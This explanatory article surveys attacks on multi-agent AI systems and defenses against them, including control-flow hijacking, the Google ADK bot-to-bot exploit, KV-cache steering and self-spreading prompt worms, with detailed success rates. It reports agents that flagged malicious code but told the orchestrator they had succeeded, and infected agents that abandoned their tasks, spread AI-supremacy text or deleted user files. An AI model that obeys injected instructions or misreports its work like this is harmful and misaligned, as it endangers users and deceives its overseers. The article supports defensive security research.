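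The tasks were multiple-choice questions in biology and physics, and programming problems from HumanEval and MBPP. In one version of the attack, the goal was to make the system move its answer four letters along, for example from A to E, or add a function to its code that scanned the names of the user's files. In the other, it was to make the system refuse the task. The table gives some of the success rates in AutoGen.

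| Structure | Biology answer shifted | File-scanning code added (HumanEval) | Biology question refused | HumanEval task refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.1% | 95.2% | 96.3% | 86.5% |
| Tree | 40.7% | 90.4% | 93.7% | 83.9% |
| Complete | 43.9% | 96.3% | 94.9% | 87.3% |
| Random | 51.5% | 82.6% | 89.2% | 84.9% |

The attack's success rate ranged from 40.7% to 99.3% across both frameworks and all tasks. The refusals are the least worrying result, since an attacker on the path can stop a system just by dropping its messages. The added code is more serious. He and colleagues suggest that the other agents accepted it because it didn't interfere with the function they had to write, while a shifted answer was easier to notice.

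The attack's success depended heavily on the victim's position. When the attacker targeted the third speaker in AutoGen's complete structure instead of the second, the success rate for shifting biology answers rose from 43.9% to 95.3%. In the tree, targeting a parent instead of a child raised it from 40.7% to 67.4%. Agents that speak later or rank higher have more influence on the final answer, and others have fewer chances to correct them. Success also depended on how persuasive the attack prompt was. The least persuasive of three prompts succeeded only 13.6% of the time in the complete structure. Each side did better when it used a stronger model.

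He and colleagues also attacked MetaGPT and ChatDev, two existing software-writing systems whose agents play the roles of staff in a software company. The file-scanning attack succeeded in 75.7% to 100% of cases in MetaGPT, which passes work along a chain with no monitoring. In ChatDev, it succeeded in 45.4% to 69.3% of cases through the chief technology officer or the programmer, who help write the code, but never through the chief executive or the chief product officer. ChatDev specifies the goal and output of each phase, which seems to have limited what those last two agents could pass on.

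Newer models resist injected instructions much better than GPT-4o, so these percentages are probably too high for current systems. The effect of position is likely to last longer, because it depends on how a system combines its agents' work. Whatever model the victim uses, end-to-end signatures would stop this attack if the victim accepts only signed messages from known senders.

### Tampering with internal states

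Some experimental systems save time by passing a model's internal state between agents instead of text. As a model processes text, it stores two lists of numbers for each token, called keys and values. It later uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant and the values to retrieve information from them. This store is called the key-value (KV) cache. In these systems, one agent passes its cache directly to the next, so there is no message for a person or a text filter to read.

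Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, attacked such a system with four agents: a planner, a critic, a refiner and a judge. Their main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They first ran the system on a set of problems with and without an ordinary text attack, and kept the cases where only the attacked run gave a wrong answer. They compared the internal states of each pair of runs to find a direction, a list of numbers representing the change the attack had caused. They then added a multiple of this direction to the internal states of clean runs, without any of the attack text.

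The system normally solved 87.0% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark. Altering the cache passed between two agents, using the main direction of change across the pairs, reduced accuracy to between 43.4% and 49.6%, depending on which handoff was altered. Random directions of the same strength in the same places left accuracy between 72.3% and 90.4%, so most of the damage came from the particular direction and not just from the disturbance. A direction trained specifically to produce wrong answers reduced accuracy to 2.7% at one handoff.

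In one problem about a calorie limit, the clean system correctly allowed partial servings and answered 48 grams. After the change to its internal state, it allowed only whole servings and answered 0 grams. The output looked normal, so an observer would have had to check the reasoning to notice the mistake.

This attack requires much more access than sending a malicious e-mail. The attacker must be able to read internal states from earlier runs and change them during new ones, for example by breaking into the server that runs the models. Wang and colleagues measured only the loss of accuracy and did not test whether an attacker could use the method to steal data or misuse tools.

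They also built a detector that learns the normal size of the numbers in each layer of the model and flags unusual ones. For changes made to both keys and values with the main direction, it caught 84.9% of the weakest and 94.4% of those twice as strong. It wrongly flagged about 4% of clean runs. It was much worse at detecting changes inside a single agent. A signature could protect a cache in transit, as it does text, but it would not help if the attacker altered the cache before the sending machine signed it.

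### Harmless parts that combine

An attacker can also divide an attack into parts that each look harmless. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies a system that splits a user's request into segments and sends each to a remote agent. The attacker writes the request and includes an innocent-looking key in one segment. The attacker has also added a template to one remote agent's hidden instructions. The template should have an effect only when that agent receives the key. At the invoice company, the key might be a reference code on an invoice, and the template might be a rule about that code in the supplier checker's instructions.

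To test whether the attack needed both the key and the template, Arif and colleagues ran the system with neither, with each alone, and with both. An attack counted as a success if the compromised agent's output contained a reserved marker word. A simulated router chose where to send each segment. For a segment about the user's account, the probability of reaching the compromised agent was a fixed baseline, plus a "routing bias" if the segment contained the key.

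With GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, the key and template together succeeded in 22% of trials with no routing bias, 51% with a bias of 0.4 and 73% with a bias of 0.8. The key alone succeeded in 3% to 5% of trials and the template alone in 2% to 3%. Llama 4 Scout gave similar results. This is good evidence that the attack depended on the combination in these two models. In some tests on smaller models, however, the template alone succeeded in 40% or 50% of trials.

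The 73% figure warrants some caution because the researchers set the routing bias themselves. In a real system, an attacker would have to find wording that made the router favor the compromised agent, and the study doesn't show how hard that is. Producing a marker word is also much easier than causing an unauthorized payment.

Arif and colleagues tested five filters that inspect single messages, from the PromptGuard and Llama Guard families. The filters' detection rates fell sharply once the researchers optimized the routing and the placement of the two parts, and the smaller filters detected almost nothing. Message signatures wouldn't help either, because the attack doesn't alter messages in transit. The researchers suggest recording where each part of a request came from and which agents handled it, so that a monitor can examine the parts together. This is difficult across two firms because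 the client normally cannot see the remote agent's hidden instructions.

### A malicious partner in the conversation

The remote agent itself may be the attacker, and it can then send any message over a properly encrypted and signed connection. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated such an attack, which it called agent session smuggling. A client agent sends a normal request. Before returning the expected answer, the malicious remote agent uses the open session to send extra questions or instructions. It can adapt them to the client's replies, and the user usually sees only the final answer.

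Unit 42 built a financial assistant that asked a malicious research assistant for market news over A2A. In the first demonstration, the research assistant asked a series of apparently harmless clarifying questions, and the financial assistant's answers gradually revealed its standing instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second, the research assistant supplied the news but also got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not requested.

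These demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. Unit 42 had not seen real attackers use it, and attributed it to the trust between agents rather than a flaw in A2A. Remote agents sometimes need to ask for more information during a task, so a client cannot refuse every extra question.

One defense Unit 42 recommends is recording the purpose of the original request and ending the session if the conversation moves away from it. This might have caught the share purchase, since the user had asked only for news. It would be less useful against a dishonest supplier checker that asks for a bank account number, because that request is relevant to its job.

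Unit 42 considers human approval of sensitive actions the most effective defense, provided the request reaches the person through a channel the model cannot influence. At the invoice company, an ordinary program could show the clerk the exact amount and account number from the pending bank transfer, alongside the account used for the supplier's last payment. If a model wrote the request instead, an attacker who had influenced that model could also influence what the clerk saw.

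## How delegation carries an attack to a privileged tool

A fraudster who can only send e-mail, and controls no relay or agent, can still get a request to the bank. The agent that reads the invoice company's mail cannot pay anyone, but uncompromised agents may pass the request along until it reaches one that can. Each agent hands over the task but usually leaves out the reasons to doubt it.

### The confused deputy

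Norm Hardy described this problem in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, with a story about a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory that held the billing records, because it kept usage statistics there too. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which that user had no right to change. The compiler overwrote the billing file, and the operating system allowed it because it checked only the compiler's permissions, not the user's.

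Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants access to it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the user had none for the billing records. The compiler would have written the output using the user's authority instead of its own.

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) found the same weakness in systems of agents. When one agent reads hostile content and reports on it, the attacker's request reaches the other agents as output from an agent they trust.

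Suppose a PDF invoice contains hidden text that resembles an error message from the document server and says the invoice is locked until the company pays a release fee of 90 euros. The mail-reading agent cannot pay, so it reports the obstacle to the orchestrator. The orchestrator's job is to get invoices paid, so it orders the payments agent to send the fee. The order arrives from the usual orchestrator over an authenticated connection, and the payments agent obeys. The table shows the information each component has about the request when it must act.

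| Component | Origin | Purpose | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail-reading agent | Known: a PDF from an outside sender | Known: extract an invoice's details | Known: reading only |
| Orchestrator | Obscured: the fee appears in a status report, with no mark on the words that came from the PDF | Partly known: pay the invoices that the clerk wants paid | Unclear: the clerk gave no instructions about fees |
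| Payments agent | Lost: the order comes from the orchestrator | Lost, except for the words "release fee" in the payment reference | Replaced by the agent's own limit, which allows any payment up to 50,000 euros |
| Bank's tool server | Lost: the call comes from an authorized client | Lost | Replaced by the payments agent's permissions at the bank |

Yang and colleagues argue that the security of a delegated action depends on whether it stays within the authority, purpose, resource and scope originally allowed. Here, the payments agent cannot check this because it never received the original terms.

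### Hijacking the order of work

An orchestrator decides what to do next partly from status reports and error messages. Triedman and colleagues call this information metadata, as distinct from the content the user asked for. Their attack, control-flow hijacking, uses false metadata to change which agent acts next. In the simplest version, a user asks for the contents of a file. The attacker has written a fake error message in it, claiming that the system can display the file only by running it as a program. The file-reading agent passes the error to the orchestrator, which assigns the job to an agent that runs code, and that agent runs the attacker's program.

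The researchers tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with four models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Crew AI worked only with the two OpenAI models. In most tests, the program opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets the attacker type commands on the victim's computer. The researchers varied the wording of the error and of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times. The table gives the share of trials in which the malicious code ran, averaged over models.

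| Framework and orchestrator | Web page leading to a malicious file | Malicious file on the computer | Older prompt-injection texts | User asks for the harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 67% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 64% | 70% | Not tested | 1% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 58% | 77% | 1% | 6% |
| Crew AI, default | 53% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 45% | 3% | 0% | 50% |

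The web attack's averages of 45% to 64% are a little puzzling, because simple means of the per-model rates that Triedman and colleagues report would run from about 49% to 77%. Either way, the attack worked about half the time or more.

One agent's refusal or suspicion does little to stop an attack if the orchestrator treats it as another obstacle or never receives word of it. GPT-4o refused 72% of direct requests to run the malicious code and never carried one out, but in hijacked systems built on the same model, the code ran in 58% to 90% of the web trials. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write a harmful program, so the file-reading agent wrote one, with a comment warning people not to run it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent put warnings beside the malicious code but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run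 the code.

Running the agents in an isolated container doesn't remove the danger, because the container still holds whatever data the agents need. In Crew AI, an attack that collected personal details and sent them out succeeded in 3% to 65% of trials, depending on the models and whether the attack came from a file or a web page.

The fake error used in hijacking is itself a prompt injection, although Triedman and colleagues present hijacking as distinct from indirect prompt injection, which hardly worked in their tests. Their comparison mainly shows that three older wordings failed where a plausible error message succeeded. Defenders can therefore infer little from a model's resistance to familiar attack texts about how an orchestrator will respond to a fake error.

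### Do models trust other agents more than people?

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested three ways to get 18 models to install malware. In the first, a user gave the agent the malicious prompt directly. In the second, the agent retrieved a document to answer an innocent question, and the document contained the prompt in hidden white text. In the third, one agent retrieved the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent, which had access to a terminal.

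The researchers reported that 17 of 18 models (94.4%) were vulnerable to direct requests, 15 (83.3%) to poisoned documents and all 18 (100%) to requests from a peer. They used six prompts, with up to three runs of each, and called a model vulnerable if the malware ran even once. A model that failed once in 18 runs therefore counts the same as one that failed every time. The most effective single prompt in each setting gives a more informative comparison, with a success rate of 0.778 through a document and 1.000 through a peer.

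Only three models ran the command when another agent sent it but resisted it in some other setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted the poisoned document, and Llama 4 resisted both the document and the direct request. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker safety rules to other agents than to people.

The experiment does not establish that conclusion. The second agent's only job was to carry out instructions from the first, and it received a bare command without the manipulative message around it. It may have complied because the request looked routine, regardless of who sent it. To isolate the effect of trust in peers, an experimenter would have to give the same agent the same bare command once from a user and once from another agent.

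Whatever the cause, if the invoice company's payments agent is instructed to execute the orchestrator's orders, it will probably do so. The orders don't include the suspicious wording from the PDF that might have alerted it.

### A public bot that could start a privileged one

In June 2026, Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security reported such a path in the public code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes two kinds of agent there. One sorted pull requests, which are code changes that anyone can propose, and could read, label and comment on them. The others reviewed code or carried out instructions, and ran only when a trusted member of the project posted a comment beginning with a certain command.

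The sorting agent posted its comments through an ordinary user account with collaborator status, so if it posted the command, the check for a trusted member would pass.

Lisichkin built a copy of the setup and submitted a pull request asking the sorting agent to post the command. The agent ignored early attempts but complied once Lisichkin presented the command as a step required by the project's contribution rules, which the agent's instructions told it to follow. The resulting comment started the privileged agent with a prompt Lisichkin had chosen. That agent's built-in tools were unrestricted, so it could run shell commands and extract the job's access token.

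The token allowed changes to issues and pull requests but not to the code. Lisichkin showed that this was enough to fake an approval. An attacker could edit a maintainer's comment to look like a request for an automated review, post a favorable review in the bot's name, and change the labels to match. A maintainer might then merge a malicious change, believing the checks were complete.

Google hardened the repository and credited Lisichkin but paid no bounty. Its panel reasoned that a maintainer still had to merge the change, and that the program does not reward reports of supply-chain compromises that require social engineering. Lisichkin's account includes no severity score.

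Days after the first report, Lisichkin reported a similar flaw in a newly added pair of agents. One analyzed incoming issues automatically, and the other wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted member posted a command. The analyzing agent could again post that command and be treated as trusted. The fixing agent's shell tool accepted only two programs, git and GitHub's command-line tool, and blocked characters that chain commands. But git can launch other programs, and the filter did not cover the agent's file-writing tool, so an attacker could run arbitrary code and steal a long-lived access token and a Google Cloud key.

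The access token's scope was not public, so it is uncertain how much damage those credentials allowed. Google confirmed that the cloud key could reach services including Vertex AI, its platform for AI models, but in a project used only to manage GitHub. It also said that code from the repository is reviewed internally before it enters Google's own codebase. The vulnerable workflows were gone by July 2, and Google confirmed the fix on July 21. It had not yet decided on a reward for the second report when Lisichkin published on August 3.

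Lisichkin calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. Lisichkin demonstrated the first full chain in a replica, although the vulnerable configuration was live and another researcher had already made the real sorting agent post text the researcher chose. There is no sign that a criminal used the chain.

### Protocol pivoting

In the ADK case, the request moved from one agent to another through comments on a website. A request can also move from one agent protocol to another. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) calls this protocol pivoting. The paper is a June 2026 draft for the IETF by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin.

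The draft describes an attack in four steps. A malicious instruction enters content that an agent processes. The agent uses an MCP tool to contact an internal service. It then delegates a task over A2A to another agent, which inherits the trust placed in the first agent. Finally, the second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity. Each protocol may apply its own checks correctly, but none verifies whether the original request justified the last step.

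Mohiuddin has reported flaws to several companies, though the draft includes no results from company systems. Over five months, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the security company Rapid7, France's interministerial digital directorate and the US federal government acknowledged MCP-related vulnerabilities, according to the French news report *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*.

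Two of the flaws have published severity scores. Rapid7's scored 2.7 out of 10, and the company fixed it in September. Google's, in its MCP Toolbox for Databases, scored 8. The toolbox followed web redirects without checking where they led, so a crafted input could make it send requests to internal addresses that the attacker could not reach directly. This is server-side request forgery, a familiar flaw in web software. Google added lists of permitted and forbidden addresses, and the toolbox now rejects an unsafe base address at startup.

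Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially prompt injection, according to a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026). The attack does start with prompt injection. Google's flaw also supports his objection, because a server that follows redirects to internal addresses is vulnerable even without a second agent. The flaw's score of 8 does not measure how often instructions cross from MCP to A2A.

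The name is still useful if it draws attention to the handoff. Better document filtering deals with the first step, and address checks deal with the second. But an agent that receives an A2A task cannot use either to determine whether a stranger's e-mail prompted the task.

The draft recommends that tool servers treat every input from a model as untrusted. They should check the network address when they connect, because a domain name that pointed to a public address during an earlier check can point to an internal one moments later. The operating system should separately limit which addresses the server can reach.

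### Authority inherited by new agents

Some orchestrators create new agents during a task. At the end of the month, the invoice company's orchestrator might start ten temporary agents to handle 300 invoices. The easiest way to set them up is to give each one a copy of the orchestrator's credentials, but then an attacker who influences any of the ten through a hostile invoice can use all of the orchestrator's authority.

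Yang and colleagues point out that many evaluations fix the participants and their permissions for a whole run, while real systems may create agents and delegate authority during it. A threat description therefore has to track which authority each new agent can reach, as well as where the attacker began.

A safer orchestrator would request a new credential for each temporary agent, limited to that agent's share of the invoices and valid only until its work ends. The agents would also need a shared budget, because ten agents with separate limits of 10,000 euros could together spend 100,000. They should not be able to create further agents unless the task requires it.

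### Limiting tools

Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task requires. *Otto Support*, a series by the security company Bishop Fox, applies this principle to tools, recommending that an agent hold only those it needs.

Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the terminal with a tool meant only to run ping, a program that checks whether a computer is reachable, and tested it with GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the malicious prompt came from a user or a document, an attacker could still run a second command by appending it to the address. Delegation made the system safer in this case, because the attack failed when the prompt came through another agent. All three models then extracted the address and dropped the rest.

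The result changed when the tool ran find, a program that searches for files and has an option to execute commands. The attack then succeeded with all three models, even when it went through another agent. Like git in the ADK repository, find looks like a narrow tool but can start other programs, so a short list of permitted programs is a poor measure of an agent's privileges.

The payments tool could accept only the number of an approved invoice, and an ordinary program could then look up the amount and the account in the company's records. The 90-euro release fee has no invoice number, so the agent could not pay it. The company could also no longer make unusual payments through the agent. Lupinacci and colleagues measured only attacks, so their tests don't show how many legitimate tasks such limits would prevent. The restricted tool would still send money to a false account number that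 someone had already entered in the records.

### Limiting credentials

Programs commonly prove their authority with access tokens. A scoped token permits only certain actions, and a short-lived one soon expires. To pay a 4,200-euro invoice, the payments agent could receive a token that works for five minutes, only at the bank's tool server and only for that amount and account, so anyone who stole it could do little with it.

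The ADK case shows why the details of a scope matter. Permission to write to issues and pull requests sounded minor, but it allowed an attacker to rewrite a maintainer's comments. Precise scoping also fails if the attacker influences the request for the token. An orchestrator that treats the release fee as genuine may obtain a correctly scoped token to pay it, unless the token-issuing service checks each request against invoices the clerk has approved.

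Agents should not simply forward the tokens they receive, a practice called token passthrough, which Bishop Fox mostly advises against. In token exchange, an agent instead presents its token to an authorization server and receives a new one for the next service, possibly with a narrower scope. The internet standard for this, RFC 8693, lets the new token name both the user and the agent acting for that user, and record earlier agents in the chain. However, of the agents listed, a service may consider only the current one when deciding whether to grant access. The token also doesn't record which text influenced the agents, so the fraudster who wrote the PDF would not appear in it.

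Abhishek Goswami's *Agentic JWT* (2025) extends the JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed set of statements that a service can verify. The extended token links an agent's action to the user's intent and, optionally, to one step of an approved workflow. It also contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the agent's instructions, tools and configuration, along with proof of who delegated the task. Each agent has its own key, so another agent cannot simply reuse the token.

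If the clerk had approved a workflow for paying confirmed invoices, the payments agent could not get a valid token for a release fee, because no step covers one. The overhead Goswami reports is a delay of less than a millisecond, not a loss of completed tasks. The defense is weaker against an attack within an approved step. A hidden instruction in an invoice does not alter the agent's configuration, so the fingerprint stays the same, and a token to "pay this invoice" gives little protection if the account number is false.

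### Fixing the permitted paths

Another approach is to check each handoff. Some defenses, including Meta's LlamaFirewall, use a model to judge whether an agent's next action is consistent with the user's goal. Later in 2025, Jha, Triedman, Shmatikov and colleagues demonstrated attacks that evaded such checks even when advanced models performed them (*Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*).

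The invoice example shows this weakness, because paying a fee to unlock an invoice does seem to further the goal of paying invoices. A checker that receives only the orchestrator's message has no evidence that the lock is fictitious. A stricter checker would also block legitimate attempts to recover from errors. Jha and colleagues argue that safety and usefulness conflict here, because an attacker can invent a problem to exploit the flexibility that agents use to work around real ones.

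They proposed a replacement called ControlValve and built CFH-Hard, a set of harder hijacking cases for evaluating defenses. ControlValve generates a graph of permitted calls between agents, with rules for each call, and blocks any call that breaks them. The idea comes from control-flow integrity, a protection for ordinary software that stops a program from making jumps its developers did not intend.

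At the invoice company, the call graph could require every payment to follow a verdict from the supplier checker. An error report from a mail-reading agent could not then reach the payments agent. However, when a task needs an unforeseen route, such as an extra step to handle a real error, the system has to stop or ask a person. A call graph also cannot detect an attack that follows the permitted route, such as a genuine supplier's invoice with a false account number.

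### Keeping untrusted data from choosing actions

Information-flow control tracks data as it moves through a system and restricts what the data may influence. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which applies this technique to agents.

CaMeL uses separate models to plan the task and to read untrusted content. A privileged model receives the user's request, but no untrusted content, and writes a short program to carry out the request. A quarantined model extracts values from the untrusted content but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the security policy.

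For an invoice, the program might extract the amount and account, request a verdict on the supplier, and pay if the verdict is positive. The hidden text about a release fee can corrupt the extracted values, but it cannot add a payment to the program, because the planning model never reads that text.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and prompt-injection attacks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a modest reduction in exchange for a guarantee that does not depend on a model recognizing an attack. The completion rate falls most on tasks whose steps the user cannot specify in advance, such as doing whatever an e-mail asks.

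The guarantee covers only what the policy covers. The program handles a false account number like any other, so it will send the payment unless the policy forbids paying account numbers that came only from an e-mail. Under that rule, a person must approve every supplier's first account, and a hurried clerk may approve a false one.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that labels data by trustworthiness and confidentiality while letting the planning model continue to make decisions as the task proceeds. FIDES hides untrusted text from that model in variables. When the planner needs information from the text, an isolated model can return an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, which leaves no room for a new instruction. The answer can still be wrong. For example, if the planner asks whether an invoice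 is urgent, a fraudster can make the answer "yes", so the policy has to limit what the agent may do based on that answer.

Labels also have to stay attached to data when one agent delegates a task to another. The invoice company can track data among its own agents, but its labels stop applying once the A2A request leaves its systems. It then has to treat the outside checker's verdict as untrusted or rely on the other firm's assurance that it can be trusted.

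## Instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent

The hidden text about a release fee stops at the payments agent, so the fraudster has to send another e-mail to get a second payment. But an injection can also include an instruction to copy it. An agent that follows this instruction writes the injection where another agent will read it, such as in a reply, a shared file or a chat channel. The next agent does the same, and the injection spreads without further work by the attacker. Researchers often call these instructions worms, after the programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. Unlike AI-driven malware, in which a model helps a program break into ordinary computers, these worms need no software flaw and spread through agents that follow instructions they read.

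Suppose a supplier's e-mail contains a hidden request to quote the whole message in any reply. The invoice company's mail-reading agent quotes the message when it answers a question about delivery dates. The supplier's sales agent reads the answer and quotes it when it writes to other customers, whose agents then receive the request too. Most of the harm comes from the payload, a second instruction that is copied along with the first and might ask each agent to forward its bank details. A false entry in a shared memory store can also reach many agents, but the agents that read it don't make new copies.

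Self-copying instructions already work against a commercial product, Microsoft's Copilot for Word. *AI Worming through Word* (Willison, 2026) describes the attack, which Håkon Måløy found. An attacker hides instructions in a document that someone later uses as source material. Copilot may follow them, altering the document it is drafting and copying the hidden text into it. The new document can then infect others, even if the original no longer exists. The instructions spread only as fast as people reuse infected documents as source material.

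### The first demonstrations

In 2024, researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and the software company Intuit built Morris II, a worm named after the program that disrupted the internet in 1988. They tested it on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model LLaVA, according to Elgan in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*. The worm used a prompt that made a model repeat the prompt in its output, as Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* explains. It targeted e-mail assistants that stored incoming messages and searched them when writing replies. If a search retrieved a message containing the prompt, the model copied the prompt into the reply.

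In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu, Zheng and colleagues used a single altered image instead of text. They designed it to jailbreak agents that can read images, making them ignore their safety training, and to spread from agent to agent through a simulated population of up to a million. In one test, half the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5 and half on InstructBLIP, and by the end the image had infected almost all of both kinds. Mixing models is therefore not a protection in itself, but the researchers had crafted the image against both models, so the test doesn't show that an image made for one would infect the other.

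Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection*, also from 2024, applied the idea to text passing between models inside one multi-agent system. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that the architecture did much of the copying in all three demonstrations. A shared memory stored the incoming text or image unchanged and later supplied it to another model, so the attack didn't have to persuade any agent that the message was worth passing on.

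### When an outbreak dies out

One infected agent may start an outbreak or infect no others. A simple model shows what determines the outcome when agents chat in random pairs, as they did in Agent Smith.

Let p be the share of agents that carry the instruction. In each round the agents pair off at random, and in each pair one speaks and the other listens. An infected speaker infects a clean listener with probability β. The chance that a given agent is a clean listener facing an infected speaker is p(1 − p)/2, where the half is the chance of being the listener. New infections therefore add βp(1 − p)/2 to the share in each round. Infected agents also recover with probability γ, perhaps because their owners reset them, and this subtracts γp. The share changes at the rate

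dp/dt = βp(1 − p)/2 − γp.

At the start p is tiny, so 1 − p is almost 1 and p grows at a rate of about β/2 − γ. The outbreak grows only if β is more than twice γ.

If β is 0.2 and γ is 0.15, the growth rate is 0.1 − 0.15, or −0.05, so the infected share shrinks by about 5% a round. An outbreak that begins with 1% of the agents falls below 0.1% within 50 rounds.

Now suppose β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1. The infection grows at first by about 30% a round, then slows as infected speakers meet more listeners who already carry the instruction. It stops growing when new infections equal recoveries, or β(1 − p)/2 = γ. Solving for the infected share gives p = 1 − 2γ/β, which is 75% with these numbers. Individual agents keep recovering and catching the instruction again, but the total stays the same.

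Real systems violate most of the model's assumptions. The invoice company's payments agent hears only from the orchestrator, so its contacts are far from random. β differs between language models, and it may fall from one copy to the next if agents reword the instruction. In the model, every recovered agent can be infected again, but an owner who has cleaned up an infection may add some protection. In a system of four agents, chance affects the outcome more than any average rate does. Experiments published in 2026 measured several of these effects.

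### Six agents on a coding project

Papadopoulos and colleagues use the term "mind virus" for an idea or goal that leads an agent to pass it on. Unlike the 2024 attacks, the mind viruses in their August 2026 study spread mainly by persuasion, in ordinary messages that the receiving agent could reject.

In the first experiment, six agents worked for 30 turns on a shared software project. Five were normal coding agents that could run commands, edit files, message each other and keep a private memory file. The sixth could only send messages and had standing instructions to promote one of four ideologies. Two were fairly benign (a love of whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems), and two were harmful (the supremacy of AI over humans and the world dominance of a particular country).

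It is hard to guess which wording will spread, so the researchers evolved it. They gave the language model Kimi K2.5 candidate instructions, each with a score for how well it had spread, and asked for altered versions. They tested each new version in four trials, kept the best, and typically repeated this for nine generations.

At the end, the researchers warned each agent that its conversation was about to disappear and gave it one last chance to write in its memory file. A separate model then scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, which required clear advocacy of the ideology, counted as infection. This test is stricter than checking whether an agent replied politely to a message, but it can miss infected agents that don't write to memory. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, scored low on AI welfare largely for this reason.

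The benign ideologies generally spread among agents running on every model. The AI supremacy ideology spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. In one run, Haiku agents dropped their assignments and began writing software to translate whale calls. In runs with Gemini 3 Flash, agents infected with AI supremacy wrote scripts to spread its text to more files and discussed "purging" agents that had not converted. Seriously harmful acts were rare, and an agent sent a command to the cloud service that hosted it in only one of 20 trials.

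The network's shape also mattered. When the infected agent could message all five others, it did much of the spreading itself. When it could message only one, which then had to convert the other four, infection rates were much lower because that middle agent usually failed to pass the ideology on. The invoice company's network is closer to this second arrangement, since an outsider can reach only the mail-reading agent.

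### A chain of agents that forget

The researchers then tested whether a mind virus could survive being passed from agent to agent many times. They connected an infected agent to a clean one, let each take ten turns, and erased the conversation. If the second agent's files now contained the idea and directions to spread it, they connected that agent to new clean agents in the next round. Each agent had a file called SOUL.md that held its character and standing instructions. The program added this file to the model's input whenever the agent started, and the agent could edit it. The design comes from OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running a personal agent.

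The ideologies tended to change as they spread, because agents paraphrased them and mixed them with OpenClaw's default instructions. Within a few handovers, a call for American dominance had become advice about the type of computer the agents ran on. The weakened message kept spreading just as well. Evolution produced instructions to copy the text exactly, and with these some ideologies stayed mostly intact through ten handovers.

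Papadopoulos and colleagues also evolved four viruses that each had agents perform an action as well as spread the virus. The actions were writing an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, tampering with a user's code commits, deleting files from a user's home directory, and running an installation script from an unknown source. All four viruses spread steadily in both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A fifth, meant to steal secrets, had some success with Gemini but failed completely with Haiku.

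Of the infected agents, 88% had saved the text in SOUL.md, and 55% of their attempts to infect another agent succeeded. The other 12% had saved it in a different file, and only 17% of their attempts succeeded, mostly because they woke up without the text in context and never mentioned it. An infection grows if each carrier meets more than roughly 1/p clean agents, where p is the chance of infecting each one. That is about two meetings for an agent with an infected SOUL.md and six for the rest. Preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions, which are kept in SOUL.md, would therefore slow an outbreak considerably.

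Self-copying instructions spread less among agents with a coding task than among idle ones, largely because infected agents worked on the task and didn't pass the instructions on. Agents were also more suspicious when the researchers presented the contact as coming from a social network.

The model made the biggest difference, but its general ability did not predict how resistant it was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the researchers planted the virus in its own SOUL.md; it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as resistant unless its SOUL.md started out empty. GPT-5.4, which had been immune to AI supremacy on the coding project, was about as susceptible to the action viruses as the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Testing a model with one kind of content therefore does not reliably show how it will handle another.

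Many of the evolved messages shared an odd, mystical style, full of talk about resonance, echoes, nodes and the survival of memory. Much of this style came from the model that wrote them, since its first drafts had nearly as much of it as the versions that survived selection. Removing the style made the harmful viruses spread less well on average, but some viruses evolved without it still spread, and a filter for mystical language would miss them.

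### A warning of one paragraph

The researchers next added a short paragraph to the clean agents' SOUL.md explaining that some agents carry mind viruses, and that one sign of a virus is a request to do something and pass the request on to the next agent. The action viruses then stopped spreading. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to clean its own file.

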